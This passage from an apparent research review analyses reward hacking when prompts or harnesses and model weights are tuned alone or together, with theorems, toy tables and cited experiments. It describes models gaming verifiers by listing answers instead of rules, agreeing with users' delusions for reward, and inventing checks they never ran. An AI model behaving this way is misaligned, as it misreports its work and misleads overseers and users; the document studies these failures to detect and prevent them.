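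Skalse and colleagues also stated that on a finite set with at least two distinct policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. The condition is needed because, if there are only two policies and one is truly better, any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true ranking, and so isn't imperfect, or reverses it, and so is hackable.

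Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so the corrected theorem can apply to prompt tuning. When it applies, some imperfect proxy is safe, but the evaluator in use may not be. Weight training can adjust probabilities almost continuously, which is closer to the case where imperfect proxies fail. It does not match that case exactly, because a network has far fewer parameters than possible outputs and cannot make every small adjustment independently.

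Hackability is also a weak warning, because it requires only one badly ranked pair, which the optimiser may never encounter. The definition includes cases where the proxy undervalues very good behavior. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they note is unlikely.

### The overoptimisation curve and its exceptions

The classic measurements of this decline are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

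They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers the score. The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope is zero. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 (d = 2.5) and returns to its starting value at 25. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

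Proxies trained on more data led to higher gold scores that declined less. A larger policy model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Random noise in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. When the optimiser selects outputs whose proxy score is higher by some amount, their expected true score is higher by that amount times

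Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

When the true score and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise in their experiments must have had a different distribution, or that some other mechanism was involved. The proxy's errors may have been worse among the outputs it scored highest.

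*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The true gain grew roughly in proportion to

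√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more gain. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the achievable gain by about 12%. The formula levels off and never turns down, so it describes how much improvement the data can support and not how much an optimiser loses by going too far. It also applies only to evaluators learned from comparisons, which leaves out test suites.

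*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns for true reward: it can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper covers methods that sample several responses and select among them by proxy score, including best-of-n.

They also present a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point. As stated, for any bounded true reward, this is too broad. Suppose an output is good, with a true reward of 1, if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.99th, and worthless otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

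0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

This is 0.63 at n = 4, 0.29 at n = 25, 0.94 at n = 500 and below 0.01 at n = 50,000. The curve has two peaks because good outputs have proxy scores in two separate bands. The best place to stop may therefore come after the first fall in true reward, but a later recovery may not last.

### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

Wahi shows how the location of an evaluator's errors changes the curve, using a system with only five possible outputs:

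| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Output c is the best. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one, a. The average true reward, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 0.3085.

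The optimiser can change the five probabilities freely, with a penalty on their KL divergence from the starting probabilities. The best new probability of output i is proportional to its starting probability times exp(λ × proxy reward of i). A larger λ means stronger optimisation, and λ = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Under proxy A, the average true reward climbs to about 0.67 when λ is near 6, where c has a probability of 55%. With stronger optimisation, d and e overtake c, and by λ = 20 the true reward has fallen to 0.398 while the proxy reward has reached 0.92. Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start as a becomes even more common, and is below 0.10 at λ = 20.

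The results differ because the two proxies covary differently with the true reward. As λ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the current probabilities. This covariance is positive when higher-scoring outputs tend to be better. It starts at about +0.10 for proxy A and −0.03 for proxy B. Optimising against proxy A eventually makes its covariance negative, because once a and b have become rare, the main choice left is between c and the two overrated outputs, and in that choice a higher proxy score means a worse output.

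Proxy A's fault is also harder to notice before tuning. On the untuned system, its average score is 0.300, close to the true average of 0.3085, because the outputs it overrates make up only 4% of the total. Proxy B's average score is 0.75. A developer who compared scores with true quality on ordinary outputs would reject B and probably accept A.

Best-of-n follows the same pattern under proxy A. The true reward reaches 0.680 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 for very large n, when the system nearly always returns e. As a rough stand-in for a prompt, Wahi also tries an optimiser that can only shift probability along one fixed direction. This restriction helps under proxy A, where the error is hard to reach. The optimiser can't concentrate on e, so it stops at a true reward of 0.603. The restriction doesn't help under proxy B, where the error is already common, and the true reward falls to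 0.042.

### What KL divergence can and cannot limit

If an evaluator's errors are bounded, the KL divergence limits how much they can add to the score. For each output, let the error be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and suppose that all errors lie within an interval of width M. Let g be the average error, g₀ its value before tuning and d the KL divergence (not its square root, as in the formulas of Gao and colleagues). Wahi derives the bound

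|g − g₀| ≤ M√(d/2)

The proof has two steps:

1. Tuning moves some probability from one group of outputs to another. Call the total amount moved V. Each unit of moved probability can change the average error by at most M, so the change is at most M × V.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that V is at most √(d/2).

With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the average error can change by at most 0.1. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.3, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2. The average error can never change by more than M, so the bound adds no information once d reaches 2.

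Long responses can reach that point even when the divergence at each token (a word or part of a word) is small, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.002 per token makes d equal 2.

Even when the bound applies, it can be loose. In the five-output example under proxy A, M is 1 and the divergence at λ = 6 is about 1.15. The bound therefore allows the average error to change by up to 0.76, but it changes by 0.13.

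For a jointly tuned pair, d has to compare the new weights under the new prompt with the original weights under the original prompt. The KL figures for Fast-Slow Training can't be used here because they measure only the change in weights.

A small divergence does not always mean less exploitation either. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs. All are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1.

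| | Probabilities | KL divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Policy that moved far | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Policy that moved little | 0.333, 0.40, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The policy that moved far exploits the proxy less than the starting policy did, because it moved away from the overrated output. The other policy barely moved, but it exploits the proxy more because it moved towards that output. An optimiser maximising this proxy would not choose the far policy over the starting one, so the table shows how to interpret distance, not how training is likely to go. In a real system, learning a new answer format, or another change made for other reasons, could also add distance without adding exploitation. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for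 a similar amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A verifier that omits one requirement can accept outputs that avoid most of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and others west, and asked for a general rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for those trains, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound ones ("train0 goes east") instead of giving a general rule.

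Wang and colleagues call different behaviors that all get the same score an equivalence class. They argue that training pushes a model towards whichever one is easiest to produce. Here, a list of names is easier to produce than a rule when the pattern is hard to find.

To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other features, and checked the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a real rule. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the second.

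The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. The training was the same except that one copy was rewarded using the original check and the other using the renamed check. In the first copy, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250 of 500. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

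So the weak verifier caused the shortcuts in this experiment. The model's ability to find real rules stopped improving but did not collapse, so this is reward hacking only in the looser sense.

Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 tasks each. GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4, while older models such as GPT-4o took none. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the training experiment because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models trained with this method took no shortcuts, though Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

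The results for GPT-5 mini only partly fit the idea of a limited budget of effort. Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tasks, where finding a rule takes more effort, as we would expect from Wang and Huang's model. But when the researchers enlarged the budget by raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high, shortcuts increased from none to more than 80, and the share of the hardest tasks it solved properly also rose, from 8% to 44%.

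The renamed check closes one loophole but may leave others. A model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colour, length and load, and join these descriptions into one long "rule". This answer would pass the renamed check even though it is still a list of individual trains. The near-zero gap in the second copy can't rule this out, because both checks that define the gap would accept such an answer.

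## Is tuning both parts riskier than tuning one?

Tuning both parts can be riskier or safer than tuning one. Joint tuning gives the optimiser more systems to choose from, including some that exploit the evaluator more severely and some that solve the task better. Which it finds depends on the task and the evaluator. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares reward hacking under prompt-only, weight-only and joint tuning against the same flawed evaluator, so this answer is based mostly on argument.

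### The equilibrium argument

In the limitations section of the SIA paper, Hebbar and colleagues warn that two optimisers can produce a harness and model that only look strong together. They reason that harness search finds harnesses that the current model can easily exploit, while weight training learns from runs collected in a harness that will later change. They expect the two to settle at a Nash equilibrium, which may score well on the verifier but be "fragile under any perturbation to either component". None of their experiments tests this argument.

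In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Here the players are harness search and weight training, and both have the same payoff, the verifier's score. A harness and a set of weights are in equilibrium if changing either one alone would not raise that score.

The best possible pair also meets this definition, because no single change can raise its score. If equilibria were fragile by nature, the best pair would be fragile even under a perfect evaluator. The definition also doesn't specify how much a change lowers the score. A pair that scores 0.90 is an equilibrium whether every replacement part lowers the score to 0.88 or to 0.20, and only measurement can show which is the case.

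Hebbar and colleagues add that neither optimiser has access to the other's update history. But an optimiser can respond to the other's current state without that history, and elsewhere in the paper they write that each update uses runs produced by the current weights and harness together. They also point out that the final pair has not been optimised for unfamiliar harnesses, but this is equally true of ordinary weight training. The coding model that did much worse outside OpenHands became dependent on its harness without anyone tuning the two together.

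Alternation may not reach an equilibrium. If there were finitely many pairs and each phase kept only changes that truly raised the score, the score would rise until no single change helped. But real scores are noisy, and weight training usually keeps its updates without checking that they raised the score. SIA's reported runs switch once from harness updates to weight training, with no later search for a harness that suits the trained model, so the resulting pairs may not be equilibria either.

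Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, alternated between training one model to write harnesses and training another to do household tasks in a simulator. Both learned from task success, in long separate phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. Most of the largest drop remained without the learned harness, so the task model itself had deteriorated. Their own method, which trains both models on the outcome of the same runs and adds several adjustments to coordinate them, reached 97.0%.

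Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they varied the length of WHALE's phases:

| Weight training per cycle (passes through the data) | Rounds of harness search per cycle | Search questions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 50.1 | 28.3 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 48.3 | 24.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 45.9 | 24.8 |

They again blame one part adapting too closely to a version of the other that is about to change, which they say leads to a local optimum, a pair that no single change improves although a better pair exists. When phases were very short, with 0.2 passes and only two rounds of search, the mathematics run became unstable instead, and they stopped it. They think that the search had accepted a harness that scored well by luck and that the model then adapted to it.

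In both studies, the problem showed up in the verifier's own score. Hebbar and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where the score stays high but the work is poor. Getting evidence about that case requires a second way of judging the work.

### When only the combination is harmful

The general case for greater risk is a result that Wahi proves in one line. Define a system's gap as its proxy reward minus its true reward. If every system in class A is also in class B, then

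largest gap in A ≤ largest gap in B

because any system that sets the record in A is available in B too. Joint tuning can leave the old prompt or the old weights in place, so its class contains everything that weight-only or prompt-only tuning could produce. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad as theirs.

In the following invented example, the worst case is much worse. Each cell gives the verifier's score and then the true reward.

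| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| New weights | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.90, 0.40 |

Weight-only tuning moves from 0.50 to 0.60 on the verifier and stops, with a true reward of 0.58. Prompt-only tuning stops at a true reward of 0.54. Both have made a small, genuine improvement. Alternation starts the same way and then continues:

1. With the old prompt, the new weights score 0.60 against 0.50, so weight training adopts them.
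2. With the new weights, the new prompt scores 0.90 against 0.60, so prompt search adopts it.
3. With the new prompt, going back to the old weights would lower the score to 0.55, so nothing changes.

The true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.58, then falls to 0.40. Tuning the prompt first leads to the same pair. The largest gap is 0.02 from tuning only the weights, 0.01 from tuning only the prompt, and 0.50 from tuning both.

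For example, a judge might give credit for the checks an answer reports. The new prompt asks the model to end with a list of the checks it made, and with the old weights, the model mostly lists real ones. With the new weights, the model writes fuller answers, which does no harm under the old prompt. With both changes, the model fills the list with checks it never made.

A team that tested each new part with its old partner would approve both, so Wahi recommends evaluating the combined system even after evaluating each component. The pair is also a fragile equilibrium, because restoring either old part lowers the verifier's score by at least 0.30. But restoring either one raises the true reward, to 0.58 or 0.54, so a large drop in score after a replacement can accompany an improvement in the work.

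Prompt search can also lead weight training to an exploit that it would rarely find alone, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the model tries. If an exploit appears in one attempt in a thousand, less than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain it. If a new prompt raises that rate to one in ten, 57% of groups will contain it, and training can quickly make it common. In Fast-Slow Training, early prompts similarly produced the first rewards on the path-finding puzzle, though those rewards were for correct paths. Wahi describes a longer chain, in which a prompt makes an exploit more common, a judge selects the outputs that contain it, and training on those outputs stores it in the weights.

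The inclusion result has two limits. First, it concerns the largest gap in the class, but an optimiser selects for the highest proxy reward, and the system with the highest proxy reward may have a small gap or none. Second, it covers every system a method could produce, and a run on a limited budget may not reach them all. In Fast-Slow Training, GEPA's own runs increased the total number of runs by 45% on CodeIO and 48% on HoVer-hard. If that total were fixed, joint tuning would make about a third fewer weight updates than weight-only tuning, and might never reach an exploit that appears only late in training.

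### When a better prompt displaces a hack

Joint tuning can also rescue a system from an exploit. In this second invented example, weight training can produce either weights that hack the verifier or weights that are good at the task:

| | Old prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking weights | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.30 |
| Skilled weights | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85 |

Weight-only tuning selects the hacking weights because they score 0.70 under the old prompt, while the skilled weights score 0.65. Alternating between weight and prompt tuning also selects the hacking weights at first. Prompt search then adopts the better prompt, which raises their score from 0.70 to 0.72. When weight training resumes, the skilled weights score 0.85 against 0.72, so training switches to them. The true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.85.

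The reason is that the old prompt limited honest work more than it limited the hack. A question-answering harness could have this effect if it allows too few searches. A capable model often runs out of searches before it finds the answer, while a model that guesses confidently gets some credit from a lenient judge. Allowing more searches helps the capable model far more than the guesser.

The inclusion result still holds here. The largest gap among the available systems is 0.40 with weight-only tuning and 0.42 with joint tuning, but the system that alternation chooses has no gap.

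This escape depends on three conditions. First, the loop has to return to weight training, because training the weights once and then tuning the prompt would leave the hacking weights in place, with a true reward of 0.30. Second, the search has to detect a gain of 0.02. WHALE tests each new harness once on 256 tasks, so a score near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, and WHALE could easily miss the better prompt. Third, the model must still make some honest attempts after it has learned to hack, or weight training will have none to reinforce.

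A small change in the numbers would also leave the loop stuck. If the better prompt scored 0.69 instead of 0.72 with the hacking weights, prompt search would reject it. The loop would stay in the kind of local optimum that Kim and colleagues describe, with a true reward of 0.30, even though a pair scoring 0.85 exists.

In both examples, joint tuning ends with a higher verifier score than weight-only tuning. The extra score comes from a new exploit in one example and from better work in the other, so you can't tell which has happened from the size of the gain.

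### Does smaller weight drift protect the pair?

Fast-Slow Training keeps the weights closer to the base model than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but this doesn't show that the whole system exploits the evaluator less, because the drift figures that Tiwari and colleagues report cover only the weights. Tuning the prompt alone can change the outputs with no weight drift at all. On HoVer-hard, for example, a GEPA prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%. A prompt could also teach the model to exploit the evaluator without changing the weights.

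The KL bound on the evaluator's average error doesn't help much either. On the medical questions, the OLMo model trained for 500 steps had an average divergence of 0.059 per token with Fast-Slow Training and 0.071 with reinforcement learning. At those rates, the bound stops being informative after about 34 and 28 tokens, respectively, even before counting the effect of the prompt.

Researchers can't measure the drift from the prompt and the drift from the weights separately and add them up, because, as Wahi notes, KL divergences don't combine this way. With an open model, they can instead directly measure how far the new prompt and weights together have moved from the original pair, but that distance wouldn't show whether the system had moved towards the evaluator's errors.

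Fast-Slow Training's advantage in learning several tasks in a row may come mostly from its changing prompt rather than from its low drift from the base model. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on three tasks in sequence, with CodeIO second. Reinforcement learning reached 20.4% on CodeIO, or 20.2% with a penalty for moving away from the base model, while Fast-Slow Training reached 40.6%. Re-optimising the prompt once at the start of each task brought reinforcement learning to 34.2%. The smaller drift may be largely a side effect of putting some of the learning into the prompt.

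### The closest experiments

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, come nearest to a direct comparison. They applied GEPA and reinforcement learning separately to the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using three deliberately flawed rewards:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. On these, the model earned its reward by giving the hinted answer.
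- Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. If the summary of a user's past conversations showed that the user trusted AI, the reward went to agreeing. For sceptical users, it followed sensible criteria.
- The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible faults in its own chain. The grader read the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the score.

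The true reward in each case measured what a developer would want: the correct answer, sensible treatment of every user, or a valid chain with real self-criticism.

Prompt search alone was enough to cause hacking. In the runs where Biddulph and Carroll told the prompt-writing model to look for hacks, GEPA generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. Weight training alone also caused hacking. With the simulated users, every saved checkpoint from reinforcement learning hacked in at least 20% of the test cases where hacking was possible. In two of the three settings, reinforcement learning also earned a higher proxy reward than any prompt, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model runs. The higher proxy reward doesn't by itself show that it hacked more, because the proxy also rewarded some legitimate answers.

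These results are hard to apply to ordinary prompt search because the prompt-writing models were told to look for hacks. Without that instruction, they seemed less likely to suggest hacks, probably because of their safety training. Reinforcement learning doesn't screen out hacks this way. In a joint system, the prompt writer would also read runs from a model that had already learned the hack through weight updates.

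Biddulph and Carroll tried something close to this. They trained a model with reinforcement learning and showed its responses to the prompt writer, while the original model followed the resulting prompts. When they also told the prompt writer to look for hacks, the final proxy reward rose significantly in at least one setting. So what a model learns in weight training can pass into a prompt. But the final system used the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both parts keep changing.

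Wahi also discusses a 2026 study by Liu, Mou and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning found more loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. The study's often-cited 25-fold gap comes from one example about social-media engagement, and Wahi warns against treating it as a general multiplier. The study compares single methods, so it doesn't show whether combining them adds to the risk.

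*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* includes a jointly tuned system and a flawed evaluator. The task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The starting evaluator did not check whether the points were inside the outer triangle. In the first phase, the model wrote a program that put points far outside it and earned 0.027, when the correct score was zero. The system then compared its scores with those of a reliable outside evaluator and added the missing check. After that, the version that also updated its weights reached a valid score of 0.036, while a version with frozen weights stopped at 0.022.

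This is evidence that weight updates help once the evaluator is repaired, but it can't show how the two versions would have differed if the flaw had remained. The exploit appeared in the first phase, so it didn't require the two parts to adapt to each other over a long period.

Two other studies compared joint training with training the weights or the harness alone. Wu and colleagues report success rates on the household tasks of 97.0% for joint training, 89.5% for weights alone and 80.5% for the harness alone. Kim and colleagues compared the same three groups with matched budgets. Neither study measured true reward separately, so we can't tell from them which method led to the most reward hacking.

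### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would combine these designs. It would use one model, one starting prompt and one flawed evaluator, and tune the prompt alone, the weights alone, or both. It would repeat each condition several times, because alternating runs can be unstable, and use an independent evaluator to measure the true reward throughout.

A single sentence can describe each of Biddulph and Carroll's hacks, and either part can learn them alone, so joint tuning might find such hacks sooner without making them any worse. The test should therefore also include a flaw that the two parts can exploit only together. For example, the evaluator could give credit for a test report without checking that the tests were run. The original harness would discard such reports and the original model would rarely invent one, so the exploit would require a harness that passes the report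 on and a model that makes it up.

Researchers should compare the groups both after the same number of model runs, including those used for prompt search, and at the same proxy score. The first comparison shows which method does more harm for the same amount of compute. The second shows whether joint tuning gets more of its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors. The results can differ because a method that raises the score faster also sooner reaches the range where the evaluator fails. The weight-only group should also get one prompt written by the same strong model that writes prompts for the joint group. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from that model's help rather than from alternating between prompt and weight tuning.

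At the end, the researchers would test all four combinations of old and new parts from the joint run with both evaluators. The amount of the gap that belongs to the combination is

gap(both new) − gap(new weights only) − gap(new prompt only) + gap(both old)

For the harmful combination above, this is 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.01 + 0, or 0.47. A value near zero would mean that each part contributes to the exploit independently and that testing the parts separately would find most of it. A large positive value would be the first real evidence of the coupled failure that Hebbar and colleagues describe.

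A smaller study could start from the medical runs of Tiwari and colleagues, who saved checkpoints every 50 steps. It could rescore the answers from those checkpoints with a stronger panel and with evaluators who don't see the rubric, to show whether Fast-Slow Training's three-point lead reflects better answers. It could also add a run that tunes only the prompt, which would complete the comparison.

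## Does a tuned pair still work when one part is replaced?

A tuned pair usually keeps some of its gain when someone replaces one part, but the amount varies from nearly all of it to almost none. Such replacements happen routinely, such as when a better model comes out, a customer prefers another coding harness, or a colleague rewrites the prompt.

### The swap test

The swap test scores all four combinations of old and new weights with the old and new harness. The interaction is the gain from changing both parts minus the sum of the gains from changing each part alone. It measures how much the two new parts depend on each other, using the earlier calculation for the gap but applying it to scores.

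These invented results, in percent of tasks solved, show three possible patterns:

| | Both old | Only weights new | Only harness new | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Dependent gains | 40 | 42 | 41 | 60 | +17 |
| Overlapping gains | 40 | 58 | 57 | 60 | −15 |

With separate gains, each new part adds ten points whether the other part is old or new. With dependent gains, neither new part adds much without the other. With overlapping gains, both new parts fix the same problem, such as a badly formatted answer, so a team can replace either one and lose little of the gain.

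The score falls after a swap in all three rows, so a fall alone doesn't show dependence. In the first row, going back to the old harness lowers the score by ten points only because the new harness was ten points better.

An independent evaluator should score the same outputs. If both evaluators' scores fall by similar amounts after a swap, the system has probably lost real ability. If only the tuning evaluator's score falls, the swap may have broken an exploit, as in the earlier example of the invented checks. A tuning score that stays high after the swap doesn't prove that the outputs are good, because an exploit can still work after a swap.

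The old harness is also a fairly easy test, since joint tuning starts from it. A team that expects to move to another harness should test both the old and the tuned weights on one that wasn't used in tuning. Otherwise, if the tuned weights score poorly there, the team can't tell whether they depend on the harness they were tuned with or the new harness is poor. Each combination also needs several runs, because the interaction combines four noisy scores and its standard error is about twice that of a single score.

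### Swap tests on tuned pairs

Two studies from 2026 come close to a full swap test, but both used only the evaluator that had guided the tuning. Tiwari and colleagues tested the weights and prompts from Fast-Slow Training separately. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a travel-planning agent, using a program to score its plans against fixed constraints. They first had a language model rewrite the agent's harness over several rounds, then trained the weights on the agent's best runs in the finished harness. They tuned on 48 tasks and tested on 72 others.

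The last column gives the interaction, calculated from the published scores:

| | Both old | Only weights new | Only prompt or harness new | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer-hard (Fast-Slow Training) | 2.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 21.2 | about +2 |
| CodeIO (Fast-Slow Training) | 22.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 43.1 | about +11 |
| Travel planning, 4-billion-parameter model | 16.4 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 37.9 | −4.4 |
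| Travel planning, 9-billion-parameter model | 32.3 | 45.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 | −12.4 |

The first two interactions are approximate because the scores for the untuned systems come from a separate evaluation, as does the prompt-only score for CodeIO, which used a prompt evolved for the untrained model.

On HoVer-hard, removing the tuned prompt nearly halves accuracy. The gains from the prompt and the weights are nearly additive, so most of this loss is the prompt's own contribution. Tiwari and colleagues also paired the trained weights with a prompt that GEPA had evolved for the untrained model. Accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 21.2% for the original pair, which they take as a sign that the weights and prompt had adapted to each other. The difference is about seven of the 221 test problems, and the substitute prompt still recovered two-thirds of the accuracy lost by removing the tuned prompt.

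CodeIO looks much more like dependence. After 650 training steps, the weights scored 25.1% without the tuned prompt, barely better than the untrained model. Weights from ordinary reinforcement learning, which never had a tuned prompt, scored 38.1%. The tuned prompt contains many instructions about answer format, such as not to wrap a plain number in a larger data structure. The model may have come to rely on these instructions, in which case some of the answers marked wrong were correct but badly formatted. Counting the unreadable answers would show whether this happened.

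In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the prompt hardly mattered. Nearly all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because the base model they used for mathematics was worse at following instructions.

For the travel planner, the gains from the new harness and from training overlapped. Before training, the smaller model delivered a plan on 55% of test tasks in the old harness and 90% in the new one. After training on runs from the new harness, it delivered a plan 78% of the time in the old one, so it had learned much of the behavior that the new harness had brought about. The larger model scored about the same in both harnesses after training. Tian and colleagues treat differences of less than 3.5 points between two scores as noise. An interaction is calculated from four scores and is therefore noisier, so −4.4 is too small to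 interpret, but −12.4 is probably real.

This is the opposite of the fragility that Hebbar and colleagues worry about. The order of the steps may explain the difference, because the harness was finished before weight training began, whereas in Fast-Slow Training the prompts kept changing to suit the weights.

Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment on web navigation, where the harness change that helped most was showing the model its last two pages instead of one. Training on the resulting runs didn't improve the model in either harness. They conclude that training can build a harness's gain into the weights if the gain comes from what the model writes, but not if it comes from what the model sees. This is plausible, since a model can't use a page it is never shown, but they tested only one benchmark of each kind. And because training produced no improvement even in the new harness, the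 experiment couldn't test whether a learned improvement is lost when the harness is replaced.

### Coding models in unfamiliar harnesses

The broadest evidence on changing harnesses comes from Thangarajah and colleagues, who ran four tuned coding models and their base models in four general-purpose harnesses. The models' developers had tuned only the weights, so the results show how much ordinary training ties a model to a harness, but not whether joint tuning makes this worse.

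The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with each tuned model's gain over its base model in brackets. Claude Code and OpenCode are coding harnesses with a separate planning phase.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (untrained) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
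| SERA-32B | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (untrained) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands runs, and the other two models on data from other sources. "Untrained" here means without this extra training on coding runs.

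Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses. They are right that the differences grow when measured in percentage points. The gap between a model's best and worst harness is 13.6 and 21.0 points for the two untuned models, and between 27.8 and 44.2 points for the tuned ones.

But a model with a higher score has more points to lose. Moving from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent lowers the untrained Qwen3-32B's score by 72%, compared with 51% for SERA, 69% for Nex-N1 and 29% for SWE-Lego. In the other model family, training increased the relative loss from 44% to 59%. So part of the divergence existed before fine-tuning, and for three of the four tuned models, training did not increase the relative loss from this move.

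The gains over the base models are more useful for judging dependence, because they compare two models in the same harness. Outside OpenHands, the tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 cases. Their average gain was 23.7 points in OpenHands and 13.6 points elsewhere, but the gains varied widely. Nebius kept about a quarter of its OpenHands gain in mini-swe-agent, while SWE-Lego, which also learned from OpenHands runs, gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands.

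The drops may also be somewhat overstated, because different settings could account for part of them. The tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier published reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three harnesses themselves. SERA's published score, for example, comes from a run with a context twice as long as the one SERA was trained on.

None of these drops is evidence of reward hacking, because a model that performs poorly in a new harness may have written good patches in its old one.

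### Answers the harness cannot read

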